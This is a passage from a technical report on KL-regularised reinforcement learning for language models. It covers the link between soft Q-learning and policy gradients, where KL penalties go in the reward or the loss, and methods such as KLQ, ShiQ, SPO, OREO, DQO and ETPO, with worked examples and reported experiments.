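Now suppose that the responses come from $\pi_\theta$ itself. Over the policy's own samples $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, so $V_\theta$ drops out of the first part. What remains there is $-\beta$ times the policy gradient of the KL-regularised objective $J$. In the second part, $R-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ averages to $J(\pi_\theta)$. For each prompt, then,

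$$\nabla L=-\beta\,\nabla J(\pi_\theta)+\big(V_\theta-J(\pi_\theta)\big)\nabla V_\theta$$

A descent step on the squared error therefore improves the policy and moves $V_\theta$ towards the policy's current score on the objective.

In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, every log-ratio is zero when training starts. If $V_\theta$ is 0.58, the reference model's average reward, then $Q_\theta$ is 0.58 for every response. Suppose the first sample is AB, with a reward of 1. The error is 0.42, so the soft Q-learning step pushes $V_\theta$ up with weight 0.42 and $\log\pi_\theta(\text{AB})$ up with weight $0.5\times0.42=0.21$. A policy-gradient method that subtracts $V_\theta$ as a baseline would push $\log\pi_\theta(\text{AB})$ up with weight 0.42.

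The same algebra works for tokens. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of the token at position $t$. The return after that token is the final reward minus the KL penalties on later tokens, $G_t=R-\beta\sum_{k>t}\ell_k$. Since $Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)=\beta\ell_t+V_\theta(s_t)$, the error is

$$Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)-G_t=V_\theta(s_t)-\Big(R-\beta\sum_{k\ge t}\ell_k\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the token's estimated advantage, which includes the token's own KL penalty. Multiplying it by $\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta+\nabla V_\theta$ and averaging gives a policy gradient and a value gradient at each position. Schulman and colleagues prove the result for returns that are cut off after $n$ steps, with a value estimate replacing the rest.

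Richemond and Maginnis published a shorter proof later in 2017. It uses a result from convex duality, that the soft maximum of the Q-values equals the maximum, over all policies, of the average Q-value minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

### What the equivalence requires

The gradient of the squared error matches the policy gradient only if the samples come from the current policy. Suppose that $V_\theta$ is one point too low, so that every response looks one point better than expected. The extra gradient terms cancel on average over the policy's own samples, but not over responses from a fixed dataset, so the policy learns to imitate the dataset whether or not its responses are good. The squared error is still a sensible loss for such data, since the optimal policy and value make it zero wherever the responses came from.

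The equivalence also requires text to be sampled from the Gibbs policy of the Q-function being trained, at the same $\beta$. Classic deep Q-learning doesn't meet this condition because the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. Sampling at a lower temperature or excluding unlikely tokens also violates it. If the policy and the Q-function are unrelated networks, the squared error gives the policy no gradient.

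Each gradient step changes the policy, so each step needs new samples. The targets must also stay constant in the gradient computation. At the token level, $G_t$ contains later log-ratios that depend on the network's parameters, and differentiating through them produces a different algorithm.

Even when all this holds, only the average gradients are equal, and gradients from individual samples can be noisier under one method than the other. The relative weights of the policy and value terms are also unusual, since dividing $\nabla L$ by $\beta$ leaves the ordinary policy gradient plus $1/\beta$ times the value gradient.

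In Schulman and colleagues' Atari experiments, a coefficient of 0.01 meant that soft Q-learning weighted the value error by 100, whereas they normally used 0.5 in A2C, a policy-gradient method with a value network. A weight of 100 made both methods unstable. When they rescaled the two parts of the Q-learning gradient to match A2C's usual settings, the learning curves nearly coincided in most games. The rescaled update is no longer the gradient of the squared error, so the experiment supports the decomposition more than it supports plain soft Q-learning.

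### KL-regularised Q-learning

Brown and colleagues' algorithm, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), applies this parametrisation to RLHF. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and a new output layer supplies $V_\theta$. The Q-values depend on the policy's probabilities and this separately learned value, so the arbitrary constant in a pretrained model's logits does not affect them.

KLQ needs targets that carry the final reward back to early tokens. A one-step target uses only the estimated value of the next state, so news of the reward would spread backwards slowly. KLQ instead uses $\lambda$-returns, which add a decaying sum of later errors to the current estimate:

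$$G_t=Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)+\sum_{k\ge t}\lambda^{k-t}\delta_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between a Q-value and the estimate one token later. Brown and colleagues set $\lambda=0.95$, so an error 20 tokens ahead is weighted at 36% and one 100 tokens ahead at 0.6%.

Computing $\delta_t$ seems to require a sum over the vocabulary, because the next state's value is the policy's average Q-value there minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. But the log-ratio part of $Q_\theta$ averages to exactly that KL cost. The two cancel, leaving

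$$\delta_t=r_t+V_\theta(s_{t+1})-Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)=r_t-\beta\ell_t+V_\theta(s_{t+1})-V_\theta(s_t)$$

The last expression is the temporal-difference error that PPO computes when it subtracts the KL penalty from each token's reward. KLQ and PPO therefore use the same errors on a fresh batch. PPO weights each token's log-probability by the decaying sum of these errors, and KLQ uses $\beta$ times that sum, up to a constant factor.

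PPO and KLQ start to differ after the first update on each batch. Brown and colleagues sampled 192 responses at a time and made four updates on each batch, so only the first used samples from the current policy. In the later updates, PPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has moved by a set proportion. KLQ has no such cut-off and keeps moving each Q-value towards a fixed target. Its updates shrink as the value approaches the target and reverse direction if the value overshoots.

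Brown and colleagues also prove a correspondence that doesn't depend on single gradient steps. Suppose that each round of training fits the Q-function exactly to a target that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the old Q-values to the new estimates. Because the policy exponentiates Q-values, the new policy is a geometric average of the old policy, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the Gibbs policy for the new estimates, with weight $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, a token with probability 0.1 under the old policy and 0.4 under the Gibbs policy gets 0.2, before normalisation. This new policy maximises

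$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_k}\hat A\Big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \eta=\beta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the old policy and $\hat A$ the estimated advantage. It is nearly the objective of a PPO variant that penalises movement away from the previous policy, except that PPO's version measures $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)$. Cautious value updates thus act like PPO's cautious policy updates. Schulman and colleagues had found a related result for small steps: damping the Q-learning targets gives a natural policy gradient step, which takes account of how much the policy's probabilities change, provided the value function stays the same.

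Brown and colleagues, however, used $\alpha=1$ in their experiments, which makes $\eta$ zero. Their PPO baseline used clipping instead of a KL penalty to the previous policy. The proposition therefore doesn't describe either method very closely, and a real network doesn't fit its targets exactly either.

The experiments used KLQ and PPO to train 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to give helpful and harmless answers in dialogue (Anthropic-HH). Each run lasted 75,000 episodes and took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards in almost the same time, though KLQ sometimes lagged slightly on dialogue. They also had a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence across a range of $\beta$, and the differences looked mostly like noise. KLQ achieved these results with settings that others had tuned for PPO.

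GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, preferred KLQ's outputs on both datasets at every $\beta$. This evidence is limited because each comparison used only 32 prompts, shown to the judge in both orders. The reported intervals are 80% intervals, which for 64 independent verdicts would extend about eight percentage points either side of an even split. The two verdicts on each pair of outputs aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Every value of $\beta$ was tested on the same prompts, so the repeated comparisons add less evidence than they would with new prompts. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ's more principled handling of the KL term may explain the preference, but KLQ and PPO also differed in clipping and advantage normalisation.

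### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO code for RLHF usually puts the KL penalty in the reward. After sampling a batch, it subtracts each token's penalty from that token's reward and treats the penalty as a constant when computing gradients. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates it.

These sound interchangeable, but they compute different parts of the gradient. For any quantity $k(y)$ that we average over the policy's own samples,

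$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)\nabla\log\pi(y|x)]$$

The first term comes from the change in $k$, and the second from the change in which responses the policy produces. Putting the penalty in the loss computes only the first term, and putting it in the reward computes only the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that an estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still give the wrong gradient.

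The two most common estimates are K1, which is the log-ratio itself, and K3, which Schulman proposed in a blog post:

$$\text{K1}=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\qquad\qquad \text{K3}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Both average to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, which is why many programs use it.

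Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8, and the policy currently gives it 0.5. Let $\theta$ be the logit of A relative to B, so $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. K1, the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is $\log(0.5/0.8)\approx-0.470$ for A and $\log(0.5/0.2)\approx0.916$ for B. When K1 is used in the reward, it multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$, which gives $-0.470\times0.5=-0.235$ for A and $0.916\times(-0.5)=-0.458$ for B. Their average under the policy is −0.347, the exact gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Because the gradient is negative, a descent step raises $\theta$ and moves the probability of A back towards 0.8.

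| Estimate and position | Gradient if A comes up | Gradient if B comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.235 | −0.458 | −0.347 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.065 | −0.158 | −0.047 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average. Its derivative is just $\nabla\log\pi$, so it adds noise to training and no regularisation.

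K3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the reference model, but its average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, the divergence in the other direction. This gradient comes from the term $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show that multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1$ by any constant leaves the KL estimate unbiased but multiplies the average gradient by that constant. The regularisation is therefore a side effect of the noise reduction, and they call it a bug.

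Putting K3 in the reward gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. Close to the reference model the two nearly cancel, and further away the difference can have the wrong sign. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and the policy gives it 0.1. K3 is then about 4.9 for A and 0.7 for B, so the penalty lowers A's probability even though it is already too low. In this example the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model whenever A's probability is below about 0.34 or above 0.8.

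Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss gives the correct total, $-0.047-0.3=-0.347$. A third estimate, K2, is half the squared log-ratio. Unlike K3, it is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its derivative has the correct average. The soft Q-learning result explains why the derivative is correct on average. With $R=0$ and $V_\theta=0$, the squared error $\tfrac12(Q_\theta-R)^2$ equals $\beta^2$ times K2 and has gradient $-\beta\nabla J=\beta^2\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

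Papers on this subject use "reverse KL" in conflicting ways. Tang and Munos use it for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, while *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses it for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

### A different optimum

Reversing the divergence changes the policy that training aims for. For whole responses, Tang and Munos give the optimum with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ as

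$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\lambda(x)-R(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda(x)$, unrelated to the $\lambda$ in KLQ's returns, makes the probabilities add up to one. In the Gibbs policy, a response's probability falls exponentially as its reward drops. Here it falls only in inverse proportion to the gap between $\lambda$ and the reward.

In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy under the reversed divergence gives the incorrect response AA a probability of 14.9%, compared with 8.5% under the Gibbs policy. At $\beta=0.1$, the probabilities are 3.8% and 0.003%. The reversed divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for any response the reference model can produce approaches zero, so the policy still produces bad responses that are common under the reference model. The soft Bellman equation, in the form used in this report, doesn't describe this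 optimum.

Language model code usually sums K3 over the tokens. This sum uses the reversed divergence at each position, but in text sampled from the policy, whereas the reversed divergence between whole responses would need text sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the summed gradient isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between response distributions.

### Penalties on later tokens

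A loss can have the correct gradient at each token and still have the wrong gradient for the whole response, because a token also affects the KL penalties that come after it. Schulman and colleagues made the same point about entropy bonuses in 2017, describing the KL term as a penalty for "mental effort" that an action can cause at later steps.

The four-response example shows this effect at its $\beta=0.5$ optimum. The expected KL divergence at the second token is 0.328 after A and 0.061 after B. For the first token alone, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to A's logit is −0.097, which pulls the policy towards the reference model's preference for A. But choosing A also leads to a larger penalty at the second token, which adds 0.055 to the gradient. The correct gradient is therefore −0.043, less than half as strong. Training with the incomplete gradient would settle on a probability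 of about 0.765 for A, instead of the optimal 0.713.

PPO's usual method avoids this mistake because it includes the penalties in the reward, so each token's return counts all the later penalties. A program can also leave out the penalties on earlier tokens, which reduces noise without introducing bias because a later token can't change them. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers another way to reduce noise while keeping the gradient estimate unbiased, by calculating part of the average exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

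### How much the wrong gradient matters

Tang and Munos first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics. Using K1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given KL divergence, as expected, because the gradient of that penalty averages to zero. Using K3 in the loss gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence to using the correct gradient. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the KL divergence was almost equal in both directions.

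The choice of KL gradient estimator mattered more when the models started far apart. In a distillation experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. Using K3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence, while the correct gradient at each token reduced it steadily. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster, and techniques to lower the noise helped further.

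Shah and colleagues compared all four combinations while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$. K1 in the loss made some Qwen runs unstable, along with every Llama run except the one at $\beta=0.1$. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably.

K1 in the reward scored higher than the other stable method. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantage was 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the science questions, so the experiments don't show that the correct gradient helps more outside the training domain than within it.

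These gains may not contradict the similar curves that Tang and Munos found. Tang and Munos compared training reward at equal KL divergence, while Shah and colleagues compared test accuracy at equal $\beta$. The same $\beta$ restrains the policy by different amounts in the two methods. In the two-token example, once A's probability has dropped to 0.1, K3 in the loss pulls it back more than twice as hard as the correct gradient does. Lower values of $\beta$ improved accuracy with both methods, so part of the advantage of K1 in the reward may come from a weaker effective penalty.

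Reusing samples weakens the theoretical case for any of these choices. PPO computes its penalties once per batch, so they no longer match the policy after the first update. Large training runs often also generate text with a copy of the policy that is several updates old. None of the four combinations then gives an unbiased gradient for the KL divergence over whole responses. Shah and colleagues nevertheless found the same ranking in such runs. On the Countdown number task, training was unstable without a KL penalty, but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

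## How can the soft Bellman equation be made into a training loss for a language model?

The simplest way is to square the difference between the two sides of the equation and minimise it over a dataset of text from any source. Without modification, this loss trains a language model badly. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) identify three faults and remove them by rewriting the equation without changing the optimal policy. Several other methods start from the same equation and differ mainly in where they store the soft value.

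### The naive loss and its faults

Suppose that a network's output for token $a$ in state $s$ is an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the soft Q-value, and let $V_Q(s)$ be the soft value computed from these estimates. The loss for one response is

$$\sum_t\Big(r(s_t,y_t)+V_Q(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,y_t)\Big)^2$$

with $V_Q=0$ once the response has ended. If the loss is zero on every possible response, the network has found $Q^*$.

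The first problem arises when generating text. The model's policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Q/\beta)$, normalised, so generating each token requires running two large networks and keeping track of $\beta$. Standard decoding methods such as temperature sampling also need adjusting. ILQL, an earlier Q-learning method for text, has this problem.

The second is the starting point. Engineers want to start from the reference model, but its logits $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ aren't soft Q-values for the new reward. If we use them as Q-values, the initial policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1+1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 11, so a token that the reference model considers three times as likely as another becomes about 177,000 times as likely.

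The third fault is slow learning from a reward that comes at the end. In a simple table of Q-values, the first update changes only the Q-value of the last token, the second can change that of the token before it, and so on, so the reward needs 500 updates to reach the start of a 500-token response. Clavier and colleagues expect neural networks to behave similarly. Q-learning programs often add a target network, a slowly updated copy that supplies the right-hand side of the equation. This steadies training, but for a language model it would mean holding a third large network in memory.

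### ShiQ's three changes

ShiQ (short for "Shifted-Q") first adopts Rafailov and colleagues' convention for the soft Q-value, which moves the reference model inside the logits $\ell$. The soft Bellman equation becomes

$$\beta\ell(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)+\beta v_\ell(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $v_\ell(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}$ is the log-partition, the term that normalises a softmax. The optimal policy is now the ordinary softmax of $\ell$. Training still needs the reference model, but writing doesn't.

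With this change, a network that starts with the reference logits also starts with the reference policy. If every reward were zero, that policy would already be optimal and training should not change it. But the difference between the two sides is $\beta(v_{\text{ref}}(s')-v_{\text{ref}}(s))$, which is rarely zero. Suppose $v_{\text{ref}}$ is 15 just before the last token and $\beta=0.1$. The error there is −1.5 without any reward, which is larger in magnitude than a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Early training would shift the logits up or down by a constant at each state. Such shifts don't affect the softmax, but learning them in a network with shared weights can also change the probabilities.

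The second change removes this error by potential shaping, with the reference model's log-partition as the potential:

$$\beta\big(\ell(s,a)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)=r(s,a)+\beta\big(v_\ell(s')-v_{\text{ref}}(s')\big)$$

When the reward is zero and $\ell=\ell_{\text{ref}}$, both sides are zero, so the loss has no gradient. At the optimum, $\beta$ times the change in a token's logit is its soft Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$, and $\beta$ times the change in the log-partition is the soft value $V^*(s)$. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so the logits can store the value in that constant, and ShiQ doesn't need a value network. The bandit method DRO needs a separate value network to work well, which takes extra memory for the network and its optimiser.

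The third change deals with the slow reward. If we write each logit as a log-probability plus the log-partition and add up the last equation from position $t$ to the end, the values in between cancel, as they did for DPO:

$$\beta\big(v_\ell(s_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)=R(x,y)-\beta\sum_{k\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\ell(y_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|s_k)}$$

ShiQ's loss is the squared difference between the two sides, summed over every position $t$. Because every squared term includes the final reward, the reward affects the first token from the first update. If intermediate tokens also receive rewards, the sum of the remaining token rewards replaces $R$.

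In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, every difference vanishes at the optimal policy:

| Response | Position | Reward | β × log-ratios from here on | Soft value here | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0.226 | 0.774 | 0 |
| AB | 2 | 1 | 0.283 | 0.717 | 0 |
| BA | 1 | 1 | 0.226 | 0.774 | 0 |
| BA | 2 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.955 | 0 |
| AA | 1 | 0 | −0.774 | 0.774 | 0 |
| AA | 2 | 0 | −0.717 | 0.717 | 0 |
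| BB | 1 | 0 | −0.774 | 0.774 | 0 |
| BB | 2 | 0 | −0.955 | 0.955 | 0 |

When training starts, the log-ratios and the values are all zero, so each difference equals the reward. AB and BA have an error of 1 at both positions, while the one-step loss would have an error only at the second. AA and BB have no error at first. Training on AB then raises the estimated value of a text that starts with A. The reward for AA is now lower than that value, so the loss begins to reduce AA's probability.

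When $\lambda=1$, ShiQ's error at each position equals that of KLQ, the on-policy method of Brown and colleagues. The gradients differ because KLQ holds its targets constant, while ShiQ differentiates through all the later log-ratios. Each token's log-ratio appears in the squared error at its own position and at every earlier one, so ShiQ's loss weights the end of a response more heavily.

### Learning from old text without importance weights

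Multi-step targets are usually hard to use with old data because an ordinary return estimates the value of the policy that generated the text. Estimating the value of a different policy requires multiplying each sample by an importance weight, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for it. Over 100 tokens, this weight is about 14,000 if the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each token, and about 0.00003 if it is 10% less likely. A few samples then dominate the average. Computing the weight also requires the probability with which each response was generated, which is unknown for text written by people.

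ShiQ avoids the weights because its equation holds for each response separately, with no average over responses. In the table, AA has a reward of 0 and AB has a reward of 1, but the reward minus the log-ratios is 0.774 for both. At the optimum, a token that reduces the reward has a log-ratio low enough to offset the reduction exactly. Every response to a prompt therefore gives the same value for the prompt, regardless of what generated it.

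Nachum and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as path consistency learning, for general reinforcement learning. They trained a policy and a value function separately and penalised inconsistencies between them along stretches of a trajectory. Guo and colleagues applied it to text in 2022, using a language model's logits as Q-values. According to Clavier and colleagues, that version had an entropy bonus but no reference model, and used an unnecessary target network. ShiQ without its second change is close to Guo and colleagues' method with a KL penalty added.

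### Testing ShiQ

Clavier and colleagues first tested ShiQ on a choice among three actions with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy was uniform and $\beta$ was 0.5, so the optimal policy chooses the worst action only 3.5% of the time. The training data came from two other policies, which chose it 70% and 90% of the time. ShiQ still converged to the optimal policy, slightly faster than CoPG, a method that compares the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO converged to a different policy because the simulated preferences always favoured the better action, whereas DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, under which 2.5 beats 2 only 62% of the time.

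The next test was a walk on a 5×5 grid, with data that mixed routes from the optimal policy with random ones. When the only reward was 7 points in the far corner, every method collected it. Clavier and colleagues then put 4 of those points at a square along the way and left 3 in the corner, and only ShiQ consistently found both rewards. It learned to reach the corner before it learned to collect the other 4 points. DPO and CoPG didn't use the intermediate reward. The experiment shows that reward positions help learning in practice, though a whole-response method given each route's total reward could in principle find both, since it would have nearly the same optimum.

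The ShiQ paper tests the method on real text by fine-tuning Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B on fixed datasets. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, a reward model scored the answers to 128 held-out prompts. ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, and DPO and DRO improved the reward less. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, ShiQ again matched CoPG, while DPO got similar rewards at a much higher KL divergence. ShiQ achieved these results with less information, because it trains on individual responses, while CoPG and DPO train on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

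These results are learning curves scored by a reward model, with no human evaluation. The sample outputs are a reason for caution, because models trained with each of the four methods often went on to write the user's side of the conversation. On UltraFeedback, Clavier and colleagues tried 11 values of $\beta$ for ShiQ but only five for CoPG and DPO.

ShiQ did best on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls functions over several turns and can earn a reward at each turn. It outperformed multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG. Clavier and colleagues attribute this to ShiQ's use of information about when each reward arrived. The benchmark had only 200 examples, and they kept 40 of them for testing, so a few examples could account for a modest lead.

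They also removed ShiQ's changes one at a time, except the first, which would have been too expensive to test:

- Without the multi-step sum, the reward didn't spread well through dialogue responses.
- Without the correction for the reference logits, the test loss started higher and the final results were worse on both dialogue and function calling.
- With a single square for the whole response instead of one per token, the results were about as good as those of full ShiQ in dialogue. A version with one square per turn also matched it on function calling.

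The advantage on BFCL-V3 therefore seems to come from rewards for separate turns, and not from treating each token as a decision.

### Soft Policy Optimization

ShiQ learns the value of every state. Cohen and colleagues need only the value of the prompt, because their method, Soft Policy Optimization (SPO), builds all the later values from the policy itself. Before training, they estimate the prompt's soft value $\hat V(x)$ by sampling. The estimate after $t$ tokens is then that number plus a running sum of log-ratios:

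$$V_\theta(s_{t+1})=\hat V(x)+\sum_{k\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|s_k)}$$

They call this the cumulative Q-parametrisation. With no reward before the end, these values satisfy the soft Bellman equation for any network weights, for the same reason that any policy is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratios. Path consistency also holds for any weights. Training only has to make the value after the last token equal the reward, so the loss needs one comparison per response.

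The loss now depends on the estimate $\hat V(x)$. To compute it, Cohen and colleagues sampled 800 solutions per problem from the reference model. They scored a correct program 0 and an incorrect one −1, and chose $\beta\approx0.087$ so that $e^{-1/\beta}\approx10^{-5}$. If 1% of the samples are correct, the optimal policy makes correct solutions about 100 times as likely as the reference model does, so nearly all its answers are correct.

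The estimate is less reliable for very hard problems. If the true success rate is one in 10,000, there is a 92% chance that none of the 800 samples is correct. The estimated success rate is then zero, which gives $\hat V(x)=-1$, and the loss for a correct solution is zero only if that solution becomes 100,000 times as likely. For all correct solutions to reach zero loss, their combined probability would have to be 10, which is impossible. The data can still contain correct solutions to such problems, because some came from people and from a larger model.

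Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competitive programming problems for 100,000 steps. They compared PPO with two SPO runs, one on its own samples and one in which half the data was correct solutions from earlier runs, other models and people. Pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts succeeds, rose steadily with SPO, most of all with the added data, and declined slightly with PPO. PPO solved 8.4% of problems in one attempt, compared with 6.3% for SPO with the added data and 6.0% without. SPO trained 85% faster, because it could use samples from an older copy of the policy and needed to send new weights to the sampling machines only once every ten batches.

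Values that are consistent with one another can still be wrong. In a shorter experiment, Cohen and colleagues looked for tokens at which the chance of success changed sharply. They estimated that chance from ten fresh completions at each point and trained the intermediate values towards those estimates, which improved performance significantly. Adding the same completions as ordinary training data made no difference, so the benefit came from the information about unfinished solutions.

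### OREO and DQO

OREO, the offline method of Wang, Hao and colleagues, stays closer to the original path consistency learning. It trains a policy and a separate value network $V_\phi$ to minimise the squared difference between $V_\phi(s_t)$ and the reward minus the remaining log-ratios. In the policy's loss, each squared term updates only the log-ratio of its own token, with the later ones held constant, so every token has the same weight, unlike in ShiQ.

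OREO trains on attempts marked right or wrong, which don't need to be paired. For the smaller of their two mathematics models, Wang, Hao and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Further fine-tuning on correct samples only | 74.9 | 50.3 |
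| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 |
| DQO | 75.1 | 49.4 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 |

The improvement was larger on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulator. In rooms that didn't appear in training, OREO completed 79.1% of tasks, compared with 69.4% for DPO and 68.7% for fine-tuning on successes. In familiar rooms, its lead over fine-tuning on successes was only 1.4 points. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from failed attempts.

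On mathematics, OREO did worse when its policy loss had one squared term for the whole response instead of one per token. Using one per reasoning step worked about as well as using one per token. ShiQ, by contrast, did no worse on dialogue after a similar change to a whole-response loss. Finer credit assignment may have mattered more in mathematics because correctness there often depends on a few steps.

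The separate value network also helps after training. When Wang, Hao and colleagues used it to choose among possible next steps on 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose by 17.9% relative to always taking the most likely token. In one example, the network's value falls from 0.816 to 0.385 at the wrong step "Betty now has \$50 + \$30 = \$80". The policy's log-ratios, which should carry the same information at the optimum, change much less. In a harder example, the log-ratios favour the wrong step, while the value network favours the right one. These are two selected cases, but the accuracy gain suggests that a separate value network can hold information that the policy lacks.

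Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO) is closely related to KLQ (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*). It starts from soft actor-critic, a successor of soft Q-learning that trains a policy and value functions together. Both DQO and KLQ build the Q-function from the policy and a learned value function, which leaves two networks to train instead of three, and both use $\lambda$-returns as targets.

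Unlike ShiQ and OREO, DQO uses importance weights. Ji and colleagues define the value of a state as an average over the tokens that the current policy would choose there. A value network fitted to old text learns an average over the tokens in the data instead, so they reweight the data. The weights matter while the policy is still changing or if the networks can't fit the data, but not at the exact optimum, where the error is zero for every token. They also introduce the large variance described above.

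Ji and colleagues report that DQO outperforms earlier methods on GSM8K and MATH and improves further when each step has its own reward. The DQO scores in the table come from Wang, Hao and colleagues, who wrote their own implementation because no code was available, so OREO's lead over DQO needs independent confirmation. The two methods are nearly the same, since their losses coincide without importance weights, $\lambda$-returns and OREO's additions.

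### ETPO

The methods so far learn from complete scored responses. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that writes code, runs it, sees the result and tries again. If each action is a whole program, the paper's limit of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,016 allows about $10^{1153}$ actions. Its method, ETPO, instead learns Q-values for individual tokens, of which there are at most about 8 million along any one program.

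ETPO trains a separate Q-network with one-step updates. For every token in a program except the last, the target is the average Q-value of the next token under the policy, minus the KL cost. At the last token, the target is the reward for running the program plus the discounted value of the next attempt. The discount applies only between attempts, so a long program isn't penalised for its length. The policy then moves towards the Gibbs policy for the current Q-values.

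Wen and colleagues report that ETPO improved CodeLlama-7B at writing data-science code and outperformed a variant of PPO. In one run on a small classification dataset, the score rose from 0.75 on the first attempt to 0.93 after 496 attempts, as the agent moved from a default random forest to a tuned neural network. ETPO's one-step updates propagate reward information slowly unless the program updates the tokens in reverse order. ShiQ's third change removes this problem.

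| Method | What it trains | Data it uses | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiQ | Policy whose logits also store the value | Scored responses from any source | Similar to CoPG on dialogue, better on multi-turn function calling |
| SPO | Policy, with the prompt's value estimated beforehand | Scored responses, new or old | Higher pass@10 than PPO on programming, lower pass@1 |
| OREO | Policy and value network | Fixed set of scored attempts, with optional further rounds | Better than DPO on mathematics and household tasks |
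| DQO | Policy and value network | Fixed set of scored attempts, with step rewards if available | Better than earlier methods on mathematics |
| ETPO | Policy and Q-network | Repeated interaction with an environment | Better than a PPO variant on data-science code |

### When a loss of zero means an optimal policy

Clavier and colleagues prove that ShiQ's loss has a unique minimum, at which the policy is optimal. The proof assumes that the dataset covers every response that the reference model could write. Because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, the dataset would have to include every possible string of tokens, and real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of these.

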